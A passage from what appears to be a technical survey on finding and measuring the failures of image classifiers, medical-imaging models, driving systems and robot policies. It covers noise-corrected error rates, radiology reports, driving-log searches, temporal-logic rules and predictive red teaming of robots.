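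The second part measures the model's bias and removes it, whatever its cause. In the blurred example, the matcher selects 7.5% of all pedestrians, and 1.05% are both selected and missed by the detector. A hand-labelled sample would show, on average, that 7.5% is 2.5 points too high as an estimate of the share of pedestrians who fit the description, and that 1.05% is 0.95 points too low as an estimate of the share who fit it and were missed. The corrected figures are 5% and 2%, and dividing 2 by 5 gives the correct error rate of 40%.

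The drawback is that this method needs a lot of hand labelling. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 pedestrians who fit, so the estimate could easily be ten points off. The full method multiplies the model's labels by an adjustable weight, which can keep the estimate at least as precise as one from the hand labels alone. The auditor could also have people check all 1,150 pedestrians the detector missed, and would then need to estimate only the total number of pedestrians who fit.

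People's mistakes are at least less likely to coincide with the detector's. *LAION-C* (2025) measured how consistently people and vision models get the same images right and wrong, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues use their trend test instead of the correction. They argue that correcting for unreliable tags requires a fixed list of tags, whereas their language model can propose any phrase. The formula would work for any phrase whose precision someone has measured, but checking 60 selected and 60 unselected cases for each of GH-ESD's 102 descriptions would take more than 12,000 judgements.

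### Chance findings among many descriptions

Even with perfect matching, a slice can show a high error rate by chance. If 162 unrelated slices, as many as in the artificial table, each had 100 pedestrians and a true error rate of 10%, the worst slice would typically show an error rate of about 19%. An auditor who looked only at that slice would see an apparent weakness and could not tell from its photographs that it was due to chance.

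The noise correction makes such flukes more common. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians everywhere, and the matcher from the first example selects 750 pedestrians for a harmless description. Their observed error rate will almost never exceed 15%, which is 1.5 times the overall rate, the cutoff Gannamaneni and colleagues used in most of their tests. The corrected rate will exceed 15% about 4% of the time, because dividing by 0.378 magnifies random variation as well as real differences. Testing 162 such descriptions would therefore produce six or seven false alarms. It is safer to test whether the observed error rates of the selected and unselected cases differ, and to use the correction only to estimate the size of the true difference.

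The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 162 tests, a slice would need a p-value below 0.0003. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it can miss many real weaknesses.

False-discovery control, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is more lenient. Suppose the 31st smallest of the 162 p-values is 0.009 and all the larger ones are above 0.05. Its threshold is 0.05 × 31 / 162, or 0.0096, so the auditor accepts 31 slices and can expect one or two of them to be false alarms. That is usually a good trade-off in a search, because someone will inspect the accepted slices anyway.

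The auditor should then test the accepted descriptions on fresh photographs. This takes 31 tests instead of 162, and selecting the worst results no longer inflates the error rates. The error rate that reached 19% by chance would probably fall to around 10%.

Fresh photographs do not remove the matcher's bias, though. A matcher that missed blurred pedestrians in the first set will miss them in the second, so both sets will give the same wrong error rate. People therefore need to label at least part of the fresh set, including photographs that the matcher did not select.

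## Medical imaging: searching with the language of reports

Radiologists already write reports on most scans. Software can search these reports for conditions that make an image classifier fail, and can treat them as the correct answers when checking a system in clinical use. But radiologists write for the doctor treating the patient, so they rarely mention a machine's markings or how a technician framed the image, and a classifier can depend on either.

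### Why the average hides untreated patients

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and found that it did much better on patients who already had a chest drain (or chest tube) than on those without one. When the model flagged a patient with a drain, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for flagged patients without one.

The average detection rate is misleading because a test set and an emergency room contain different patients. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of pneumothoraces with a tube and 50% of those without. If 80% of the cases have tubes, as in that test set, it finds 86% overall. Among newly arrived patients, who don't have tubes yet, it finds only half. These misses are even harder to see in overall accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax and 10 of those patients are untreated, missing five of the 10 lowers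 accuracy by only half a percentage point.

The same researchers tested whether software could find the pattern without a radiologist. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the model's internal vectors. Tubes appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. The method had little success on X-rays of bones and joints, and it doesn't describe what the images in a group have in common.

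Once someone has named the problem, developers can work on it. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that detects tubes as well as pneumothorax. It performed about equally well with and without tubes, and found real cases that had been missed in a large collection of X-rays.

### LADDER: from a classifier's vectors to report sentences

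Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use report sentences to name what a classifier depends on. For chest X-rays, they tested a classifier trained on a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. The sentences came from a different collection, MIMIC-CXR, since the method doesn't need a report for each image. It works as follows:

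1. A linear formula converts the classifier's internal vector for each image into a vector in a joint embedding built for chest X-rays.
2. The program averages the vectors of the pneumothorax images that the classifier got right, and subtracts the average for those it missed.
3. It retrieves the 100 report sentences whose vectors have the largest dot product with this difference.
4. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and lists features the classifier may rely on. It also writes five test sentences for each feature.
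5. The program averages the vectors of the five sentences and computes each image's similarity to the result. Images below a threshold count as lacking the feature. They form an error slice if their error rate is at least ten points above the rate for all pneumothorax images.
6. To repair the classifier, the program retrains its last layer on a set balanced between images with and without the feature. It makes one version per feature and uses the version whose feature best fits each new image.

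Suppose the space had two axes, one for signs of a collapsed lung and one for tubes. If the correctly classified images average (4, 3) and the missed ones average (4, 0.5), the difference is (0, 2.5). The sentence "chest tube in place" at (0, 5) then scores 12.5, while "large pneumothorax" at (5, 0) scores 0 because both groups have the same average on the collapsed-lung axis.

Domino describes what a group of failures has in common, whereas LADDER describes what the successes have and the failures lack. LADDER's approach suits radiology, where the dangerous condition is often the absence of something. Many reports mention a chest tube when one is present, but a radiologist has little reason to write that a patient doesn't have one.

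For the chest X-ray classifier, GPT-4o's suggestions included chest tubes and loculated pneumothorax, in which air is trapped in a pocket. The classifier found about 98% of the pneumothoraces that the program sorted as having tubes and 31% of the others.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested two mammography classifiers that rely on calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. One used the RSNA collection, with 11,913 patients, and the other used VinDr, with 5,000 examinations from Vietnam. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the cases without the helpful feature:

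| Cases | Ordinary training | Best competing repair | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax without a tube (NIH) | 60.3 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| Cancer without calcifications (RSNA) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 76.4 |
| Abnormality without calcifications (VinDr) | 45.6 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

The repairs had little effect on overall performance, lowering the AUC by at most 0.012. The RSNA result is weak evidence, though. The collection has 486 patients with cancer, and the test set contains a tenth of all patients, so about 49 of the test patients have cancer. LADDER's four-point lead therefore amounts to at most two patients.

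### Why the measured gap is too wide

The original classifier's accuracy on patients without tubes is 60.3% in the table but 31% in LADDER's own split. The table uses separate labels for tubes, while the split uses similarity scores that the program computes from the classifier's internal vector, which also determines the classifier's answer.

This makes the split partly circular. The correct images' average similarity score minus the missed images' equals the dot product of the test sentences' average vector with the difference from step 2. GPT-4o writes the test sentences from report sentences that were chosen for their large dot product with that same difference. Missed images will therefore tend to score lower, even if the feature is equally common in both groups. The threshold or the choice of images may also contribute to the discrepancy.

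The separate labels confirm that the classifier does worse on images without tubes. For a suggestion such as loculated pneumothorax, someone would have to label a sample of images before trusting the size of the gap. Ghosh and colleagues leave it to clinicians to validate the suggested features and give no results from such a review. They also trained and tested the chest classifier on the same collection, so the repair may not work at other hospitals.

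LADDER suggested chest tubes with each of three language models and with each of four joint embeddings for chest X-rays. But researchers already knew about the tubes, so this consistency is weaker evidence of how the method would do with an unknown weakness. All the language-model calls in the study cost about $28.

Ghosh and colleagues also had two models, CheXagent and RaDialog, write reports from the X-rays. Searching these reports worked less well than searching real ones, whereas for everyday photographs, generated captions worked about as well as the usual ones. The weaker results on X-rays may be partly due to the models' instructions, which listed findings such as pneumonia and pneumothorax but did not mention tubes.

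For mammograms, the "reports" were template sentences that some of the same researchers had written with a radiologist for an earlier project. They cover nine features, including masses, breast density and calcifications. LADDER could find the reliance on calcifications because the templates already included them.

### What reports leave out

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often omit findings that don't matter for the patient's care. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the existing labels marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease, which is common and seldom urgent. When the text omits a finding, an auditor can't search for the condition, and a classifier that correctly detects it appears to be wrong.

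Features of the image itself are even less likely to appear in a report. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. It was 99.1% accurate on test images from the same two collections, mostly because it had learned to tell the collections apart. Clues included the field of view and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the left or right side. Searching the reports would probably not reveal this, because radiologists have no reason to describe what those letters look like.

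Data that machines record automatically can fill some of the gaps. In another test, Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model metadata instead of sentences, using correctly classified cancers in RSNA. It suggested age as a factor, and accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. It also suggested a setting that determines whether low pixel values appear white or black, and accuracy differed by ten points between the two options. Radiologists don't mention this setting in reports. It may reflect the make of machine or the hospital, so changing the setting alone might not help.

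### Editing a scan with words and outlines

RadEdit can test a suspected weakness even if the reports never mention it. Pérez-García and colleagues trained an image generator on 487,680 chest X-rays paired with report summaries or lists of findings. RadEdit turns an X-ray into noise and then removes the noise step by step, guided by a prompt. To remove a disease, it uses the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common phrase for a normal X-ray.

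Two outlines control the edit. The prompt applies only inside the first, which surrounds the disease. Inside the second, the program restores the original image after every step to protect features such as a chest tube. Outside both, the generator can adjust the image without following the prompt, so the edit leaves no visible seam.

The second outline is necessary because the generator has learned the same association as the classifiers. When the researchers used LANCE, which edits images using only a prompt, to remove a pneumothorax, the chest tube disappeared too.

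The main test sets contained X-rays from which RadEdit had removed the disease but not the misleading clue. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, positives and negatives from different collections | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, both from related collections | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax, standard training | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline tubes | 93.7 | 81.7 |

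If the edits had failed to remove the disease, classifiers that still detected it would have been correct. Failed edits are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the classifiers in the second and fourth rows labelled most of the edited images as disease-free. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the remaining 12-point drop in the last row to some continued reliance on tubes, but imperfect edits could also explain part of it.

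These images show patients who have a tube but no longer have a pneumothorax, so they test for false alarms. Missing an untreated pneumothorax is more dangerous, and to test for that, an auditor would have to remove the tube from the image and leave the pneumothorax. A classifier that relies on tubes would probably fail both tests, but the 17.9% does not measure how many untreated patients it would miss.

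The method produced 628 test images of tubes without pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set. It also worked on X-rays from collections outside the generator's training data. But people still have to suspect the weakness in advance and draw the outlines. The method also can't make some edits. For example, enlarging the heart changes the shape of the lungs, so the existing lung outlines would no longer be correct.

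### Matchers built for medicine

A general model such as CLIP learns mostly from everyday pictures on the web. *Generative AI and foundation models in medical image* explains that models transfer poorly when their training images differ greatly from those in the new task. Chest X-rays look much alike, and the difference between a healthy lung and one with a small pneumothorax may be one faint line. An embedding that separates dogs from stop signs well may place X-rays of these two lungs in nearly the same spot.

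Shrinking the image can make this worse. The mammography classifier in the RSNA test takes images of 1,520 by 912 pixels, whereas many general models work at about 224 by 224. A tiny calcification can disappear before the matcher processes the image.

*AI-Driven Digital Pathology* describes BioViL and MedCLIP, specialised medical matchers that learn from X-rays and their reports. A newer model, MedSigLIP, is a general joint embedding adapted with over 33 million medical image-text pairs, according to *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* The pairs cover chest X-rays, skin, eyes, tissue samples and cross-sectional scans such as CT.

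Training on reports gives a matcher the right vocabulary, but it also passes on the reports' omissions. If reports never mention side markers, the matcher has little chance to learn what the term refers to in an image. Pérez-García and colleagues used a specialised model, BioViL-T, to discard edits that did not fit the prompt, but they note that it was not suited to detecting the artefacts left by other editing methods.

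Better wording can also raise a matcher's accuracy for the wrong reason. When Ghosh and colleagues had a joint embedding choose between "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" on the NIH images, it was right 49% of the time. Descriptions based on LADDER's suggestions raised this to 68%. One of the leading suggestions was the presence of chest tubes, so the matcher may have started using the same shortcut as the classifier.

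Skin photographs often come without a report, so researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford built MONET ("medical concept retriever"), as described in the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024). MONET is a joint embedding trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from medical articles and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. It scores how well a photograph fits a medical term such as "ulcer". An auditor can score a whole collection and check whether a classifier makes more mistakes on photographs with high scores.

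*Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, reports that dermatologists verified MONET's labels and that MONET outperformed models trained on labelled clinical images. This supports using MONET to match images with descriptions, but an auditor must still check the classifier's mistakes to confirm that any weaknesses found this way are real. Published figures tend to show clear examples, so MONET may be less reliable on blurred or badly lit photographs from ordinary clinics.

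### Using reports to check deployed systems

After a hospital installs a system, a language model can read the new reports and compare them with the system's answers. In *Beyond FDA Clearance*, Dapamede, Li and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3 to do this for two commercial tools, one that detects blood clots in the lungs and one that detects bleeding inside the skull.

*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract the type, location, age and size of each bleed from a year of head CT reports. Three trainee doctors labelled 500 examinations, and board-certified radiologists decided the final labels for 100 of them, which were used for the final test. GPT-4o detected 96% of the findings present and correctly ruled out 97% of those absent.

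The bleed detector's sensitivity (the share of bleeds it finds) was 81.5%, compared with 93.6% in the figures used for its approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The extracted labels also showed where it did worse:

| Bleeds | Sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|
| Acute | 86.8 |
| Chronic | 66.8 |
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9 |
| Small | 75.2 |
| In several compartments of the head | 93.6 |
| In one compartment | 77.8 |

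Using reports let the auditors examine dozens of conditions without anyone labelling 48,208 scans by hand. But even a low error rate in reading the reports would greatly change the detector's overall sensitivity figure. The language model found 3,136 bleeds, so about 45,000 reports described none. If it wrongly found a bleed in 1% of those, about 450 of the 3,136 would be false. The detector would have been correct not to flag them, and its true sensitivity would be about 95%.

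The test on 100 examinations is too small to rule this out. But the true rate of such mistakes must be below the 3% found in that test, because at 3%, over 40% of the supposed bleeds would be false, and the detector could not have matched 81.5% of them. The differences between types of bleed are probably partly real, since small bleeds are harder to see. But reports may also describe small or old bleeds less clearly, which would produce more labelling mistakes in the same groups.

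Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes more closely in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, using 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Nine language models read the summary of each scan's report. Two experienced radiologists then reviewed 1,726 summaries, mainly those where the models disagreed with the bleed detector. They judged 14% of these summaries too ambiguous or incomplete to show whether there was a bleed. For example, "No change" is useful to a doctor who has the previous report, but not to a program that has only the current one.

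The best language model detected 85% of the bleeds in the clear summaries, and 78% of the bleeds it reported were real. These figures are lower than GPT-4o's in the other study partly because the radiologists reviewed mostly difficult cases. The models often counted swelling or bruises on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, because the instructions asked for "intracranial" bleeding but did not explicitly exclude the scalp.

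Combining the models made the audit more stable, but it could not correct errors in the reports. The radiologists had seen the detector's answer before they wrote their reports. If the detector missed a bleed and the radiologist then overlooked it, the report would match the detector's answer and the audit would count the case as a success. This is the problem of shared mistakes again, but here the detector's mistake may cause the radiologist's.

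Language models are unlikely to detect this from the text. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on radiology reports without giving them examples, and neither reliably caught the errors. Newer models may do better, but a coherent report can still omit a bleed.

Which cases people review also matters. Flanders and colleagues describe an earlier study of 332,809 head CTs from 37 practices, in which people checked the images and reports of 200 scans. The detector had flagged all 200, so the sample could not contain a bleed that the detector had missed.

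*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) compares a detector's output with those of several other image models instead of using reports. This can warn a radiologist before any report exists, though the other models may make the same mistakes.

Hospitals may soon need such alternatives. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if software reports normal X-rays on its own, auditors no longer have a radiologist's report to compare with its result. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software classified as normal. The radiologists should preferably not know the software's result, so that its mistakes don't influence their reports.

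## Finding described events in driving logs and simulations

Unlike most radiology scans, driving recordings don't come with written reports of everything in them, so an auditor who wants to know how a car copes when "a vehicle turns left across our path in the rain" has to find such moments in recordings or create them in a simulator. For searching recordings, the best results so far come from short programs that a language model writes from the description. These programs still make many mistakes, and even a correct match shows only that the event happened, not that the car handled it badly.

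### Why a single image is not enough

A single photograph can show rain and a car at an angle in front of ours, but not whether that car is turning, waiting or parked. To match a description such as "a car turns left in front of us in the rain", software has to recognise the same car in successive frames, detect that its heading swings left, compare its path with ours, and find when the turn begins and ends.

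Using several frames doesn't help identify the direction of movement if the software ignores their order. *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) averages the CLIP vectors of five frames from each three-second window. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so five frames of a car entering a lane produce the same vector as those frames in reverse, which show the car leaving the lane.

A program can check the order of events directly. *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (2025) describes one that looks for a truck changing lanes and a nearby car braking hard soon afterwards. This is a reasonable way to find cars that a truck has cut off, but some of the cars it finds may have braked for a red light. The videos in NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* come with human annotations of causes as well as positions and times.

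### Programs that search tracked objects

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 1,000 driving logs, each 15 to 20 seconds long. Each of its 10,000 queries pairs a description of an event with a log. The event occurs in the log for 7,910 queries and is absent for the other 2,090.

Their search method, RefProg, has three steps:

1. A perception model turns camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements) into tracks. A track records one object's type, position, size and heading over time.
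2. A language model reads the description and a list of 28 basic functions, such as "turning", "near" and "changing lanes", and writes a program that combines them.
3. The program runs on the tracks and returns the objects and times that fit.

For the left-turn example, the program could select all vehicles, keep those turning left, and then keep those that cross in front of our car.

Log-level balanced accuracy measures how well a method can tell which logs contain the event. It is the average of two shares: the logs with the event that the method accepts, and the logs without it that the method rejects. A method that accepts every log scores 50%. The table gives the results in percent, including a test of GPT-5 that Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2026) added in the final version of *RefAV*:

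| Method | With tracks from software | With tracks from human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every object of the right type | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| Image-text similarity with CLIP | 51.1 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5, given the tracks and a map | 58.4 | not tested |
| RefProg's programs | 71.8 | 81.1 |

Image-text similarity was barely better than chance. It compared the description with a cropped picture of one object, which leaves out most of the surroundings and everything before and after. Programs did much better, and accurate tracks raised their score by nine points. Perception errors therefore account for about a third of the shortfall from 100%. Most of the rest probably comes from the programs and the limited set of functions.

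A score of 72% is still low for rare events. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 logs contain the event, and that the program correctly classifies 72% of the logs with it and 72% of those without it. The program finds about seven of the ten but also selects 277 others, so someone has to review about 40 logs for each one that contains the event.

The benchmark also favours programs. A language model produced 9,880 of the 10,000 queries by combining the same 28 functions, and people then corrected the results. Nearly every query therefore has a program that expresses it well, but an engineer's own description may not. On nuPrompt, a collection by other researchers, RefProg only narrowly beat the best trained competitor, scoring 0.265 to 0.259 on a tracking measure when both used the same detector. This is still a respectable result because RefProg was not trained on nuPrompt.

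RefProg's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. The benchmark's main tracking score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a method finds the right objects, follows them and gets the times right. RefProg scored 50.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 42.3 with GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 37.2 when it worked without the function library and wrote its own code for each log. The library also reduced the cost of the GPT-5 test from about $78 to $14, partly because one program can search every log.

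### How a program misreads a description

A language model generated the benchmark's programs and descriptions, succeeding about 70% of the time. People spent 200 hours checking and correcting its output. Davidson and colleagues describe two common kinds of mistake.

The program can reverse a relation in the query. Given "bicycles in front of the car", it may look for a car in front of bicycles, which is a different scene. It may also find the right scene but return the car instead of the bicycles, which is harmless if the auditor only needs the recording. Comparing the query with captions has a similar problem. According to the supplement to *RefAV* (2026), the query "car to the left of a pedestrian" is close to captions for both the car and the pedestrian, so similarity alone doesn't show which one the query is about.

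The program can also leave out a condition. For "bicycles traveling against traffic", one program selected bicycles heading in the opposite direction to our car, but didn't require them to be on our side of the road. It would therefore return every ordinary cyclist in the oncoming lane. If a car handles those cyclists well, its mistakes with the few wrong-way cyclists will be easy to miss.

An engineer can read the program, notice the missing condition and add it, but has no comparable way to correct a CLIP vector. However, RefProg runs its programs without a human checking them.

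Reading the program won't reveal objects missing from the tracks. If the perception model misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the search can't return that encounter, and the car's own detector may well miss the same person, which is again the problem of shared failures. *RefAV* also ignores objects more than 50 metres away, a distance a car covers in 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h, because current tracking is too unreliable at long range.

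The basic functions don't cover weather or lighting either, so RefProg could find the left turn in the opening example but would have trouble with the rain.

### Adding images and revising the programs

CLIP is poor at identifying events, but it can narrow the search. Chen and Greer divide each 15-second log into 13 overlapping windows and search only the five that CLIP ranks closest to the description. In their tests, this raised HOTA-Temporal from 40.2 to 48.3, probably because CLIP can recognise whether a bus is present even if it can't identify what the bus is doing. Giving the language model examples of successful programs added three points, and adding a model that compares descriptions with tracks contributed two. The full system also took 24 seconds per search instead of 43. But if CLIP excludes the window with the event, the later steps can't recover it.

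The RefAV team made the benchmark harder for its 2026 challenge. According to the code page for *RefAV*, the organisers increased the number of visual events from 120 to 600 and included logs with and without the event for every description. RefProg scored about 50 in 2025 but 26.3 on the 2026 leaderboard, as reproduced in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The fall in the winning score from 53.4 to 38.5 therefore doesn't mean that the methods got worse.

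AutoMine came third in 2026 with 36.4, and first at identifying the moments when an event occurs. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, measured its performance as they added each part:

| Setup | HOTA-Temporal | Log-level balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One program per description | 22.1 | 68.0 |
| Plus repaired tracks | 24.0 | 71.6 |
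| Plus improved functions and a VLM | 31.5 | 77.0 |
| Plus revision after running the program | 34.0 | 80.0 |
| Plus controlled rewording | 35.0 | 79.8 |

The third row, which combines two changes, shows the biggest improvement. The researchers made the functions less sensitive to errors in single frames, and they added functions that use a VLM to check for things the tracks don't record, such as rain, traffic lights or a wet road. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

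AutoMine then runs the program on some of the logs and summarises the results. The language model uses the summary to fix reversed relations, wrong object types and thresholds that are too strict. This helped on the benchmark, but it could mislead an auditor looking for a very rare event. If the program correctly finds nothing, the language model might loosen the conditions until something matches.

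The last step rewrites the description before the language model turns it into a program. The instructions forbid swaps that would change the meaning:

- "passing" and "overtaking"
- "braking" and "slowing"
- "changing lanes" and "merging"
- "stopped" and "parked"
- "near" and "next to"

A car waiting at a red light has stopped but hasn't parked, so the fourth swap could fill the results of a search for parked cars with cars queuing in ordinary traffic. The controlled rewording raised HOTA-Temporal by one point and slightly lowered log-level accuracy. Cao and colleagues report a single figure for each setup, so differences this small may be due to chance.

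Deng and colleagues added a VLM that discards a program's matches if it doesn't recognise the event in the video. Their system came eleventh with a score of 27.9, and its log-level accuracy was slightly below RefProg's (69.3% against 70.5%). The systems differ in other ways too, but this kind of check can't recover events that the program missed, and it discards true matches when the VLM fails to recognise the event.

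### Turning a rule into a number

Once an auditor has found an event, temporal logic can help to judge what the car did. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, and one version, signal temporal logic, works with measured quantities such as distance. It expresses the rule "always stay 2 metres from pedestrians" as

□ (d(t) ≥ 2)

where □ means "always" and d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian at time t. The margin shows how far the car was from breaking the rule:

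margin = minimum over t of (d(t) − 2)

If the distances are 5, 3.1 and 1.6 metres, subtracting the required 2 metres gives 3, 1.1 and −0.4. The margin is the smallest of these, −0.4, so the car broke the rule by 40 centimetres. A rule can also include order and duration. For example, □(c → ◇[0,1] b) means that whenever a vehicle turns across our path (c), our car brakes (b) within one second.

In a simulator, an optimiser can search for the lowest margin. Suppose it varies when a pedestrian steps into the road. The margin is 1.1 if the pedestrian steps out immediately and 0.3 after a half-second delay. The car passes both times, but the second run is closer to a violation, so the optimiser tries a longer delay and gets −0.4, which is a violation. If the simulator reported only "pass" or "fail", the first two results would be the same, and the optimiser would have no basis for choosing a longer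 delay.

*Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes LawBreaker, a tool that translates traffic laws into signal temporal logic and varies simulated scenarios to find different ways of breaking those laws. People still have to set up the initial scenarios by hand.

A precise formula can still express the wrong rule. Suppose the rule is that d(t), the distance between the car and a pedestrian, must be at least 2 metres. The ego vehicle in *RefAV* is 4.877 metres long, so if d(t) is measured from the car's centre, a pedestrian touching the front bumper is about 2.4 metres away. The car could hit someone without breaking the rule.

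### How reliably language models write the formulas

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation of three sets of instructions into temporal logic, counting a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended one. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 91.0% of robot errands, 74.0% of sentences with nested conditions, and 97.2% of commands to a mine rover. GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of Claude Opus 5.5 on each set.

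These results are only indirect evidence for the 2-metre rule. The tests used linear temporal logic, which is built from statements that are either true or false, such as "the robot is at street 5", and doesn't produce a margin. The researchers leave signal temporal logic to future work.

Other tests show that a translator can write valid formulas that have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose formulas were grammatically valid 93.7% of the time but had the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. The best of the older general models in the same test produced the intended meaning 15.4% of the time.

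A major difficulty is connecting the words to the right quantities in a particular system. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, point out that the near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks don't measure this step. *GinSign* (2025) reports a comparison in which one older translator got the logical structure right every time. When it also had to link each term to the system, its accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue, and 39% for a warehouse. Measuring distance from the centre of the car instead of the bumper is the same kind of mistake.

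An auditor can catch some of these errors by running the formula on a few short sequences with known answers. For the 2-metre rule, one sequence should have a pedestrian touching the bumper, which the formula should report as a violation. English and Walker's benchmark includes example sequences for checking formulas.

### Building a scenario from a description

If the logs don't contain the event, a language model can write a script to simulate it. Text2Scenario uses GPT-4 to break a description into elements such as the road layout, the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles. It then picks matching pieces of code from a library and joins them into a script.

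Cai and colleagues placed 92 descriptions, some from US and Chinese safety agencies, in different parts of the simulator's maps to get 368 scenarios. GPT-4 identified 92% of the elements correctly, including 99% of weather types. It did worst on other vehicles' behaviour, which is usually what makes an event worth testing. It correctly identified 74% of actions such as yielding or slowing down and 77% of actions such as changing lanes. If the two kinds of error are independent, GPT-4 gets both right only 57% of the time.

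About 87% of the scripts ran without errors. Fifteen students watched 23 of the resulting scenarios and rated how well they matched the description, with an average score of 0.97 out of 1. That seems high given the errors in behaviour, but the students may have accepted small differences, such as a car slowing down instead of yielding. GPT-4 took about a minute per scenario, while human experts took more than ten minutes but almost always produced a working script.

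### Whether the car handled the event badly

Cai and colleagues ran four driving systems through the scenarios and counted 533 safety violations: 205 broken traffic rules, 150 collisions and 178 time-outs. A time-out means the car didn't reach its destination in time, which isn't necessarily dangerous. The researchers also suspect that some time-outs by one system, Apollo, happened because the software linking it to the simulator lost its connection. At least part of the total is therefore a poor measure of how well the systems drive.

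Some collisions are unavoidable. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop (15² / (2 × 7)). If an optimiser makes a pedestrian step out 10 metres ahead, the margin will be negative even if the car brakes immediately. The auditor should limit the search to situations that a good driver could handle, or compare the result with what the best possible braking and steering would achieve.

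A driving log shows how the car drove at the time, perhaps with older software or a human driver, and the new software might drive differently. Chen and Greer describe the search as a way to choose events for re-simulation and failure analysis. In a simple replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the simulated car does. If the new software brakes earlier, the car behind may hit the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

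As with photographs, the auditor also needs a comparison. A car that sometimes comes too close to vehicles turning left in the rain may do so just as often on dry roads, and a search may find too few turns in the rain to compare the two rates.

A VLM can judge events that nobody has written a rule for, but the evidence so far on its accuracy is discouraging. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,275 cases, each a driving scene with a proposed action. People had labelled each action as unsafe, safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose, or reasonable, and GPT-4o had to do the same. It recognised 72% of the unsafe actions but only 24% of the reasonable ones, and it called 37% of the reasonable ones unsafe.

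The researchers then gave GPT-4o descriptions of similar situations from ordinary driving and from crash reports. It now recognised 53% of the reasonable actions, but only 50% of the unsafe ones. The researchers suggest that when the search found no similar crash, GPT-4o treated this as weak evidence that the action was safe. Having it consider alternative actions first reduced the share of unsafe actions it called reasonable from 36% to 24%. Newer models may do better, but a small collection of crashes will always lack some dangerous situations. Patrikar and colleagues propose that when the search finds no close precedent, the model should reason explicitly about what could go wrong.

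## Testing robot policies against described conditions

A laboratory with one robot arm rarely has recordings of it working under blue light or next to a stranger, whereas a car company can search its driving logs. Setting up each condition takes time, and some conditions would put people or equipment at risk. Researchers therefore use text descriptions to alter the robot's camera images and predict how its policy (the learned rule that turns observations into movements) would perform. The predictions are often accurate enough to rank conditions by difficulty. They are much less reliable for failures that depend on touch, which vision-language models also tend to miss when they evaluate a robot's work.

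### Predicting failure from an edited first image

Google DeepMind's RoboART, described in *Predictive Red Teaming*, starts with photographs that the robot's cameras took at the beginning of ordinary attempts. An auditor writes an instruction such as "add a person close to the table", an image generator edits the photographs to match, and a VLM rejects bad edits. RoboART then measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy.

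The policy turns each image o into an internal vector φ(o) before choosing a movement. RoboART compares this vector with those of ordinary training images and averages the distance to the k nearest:

s(o) = average of [1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))] over the k nearest training images

An image counts as an anomaly if s(o) is above a threshold τ. For a condition f,

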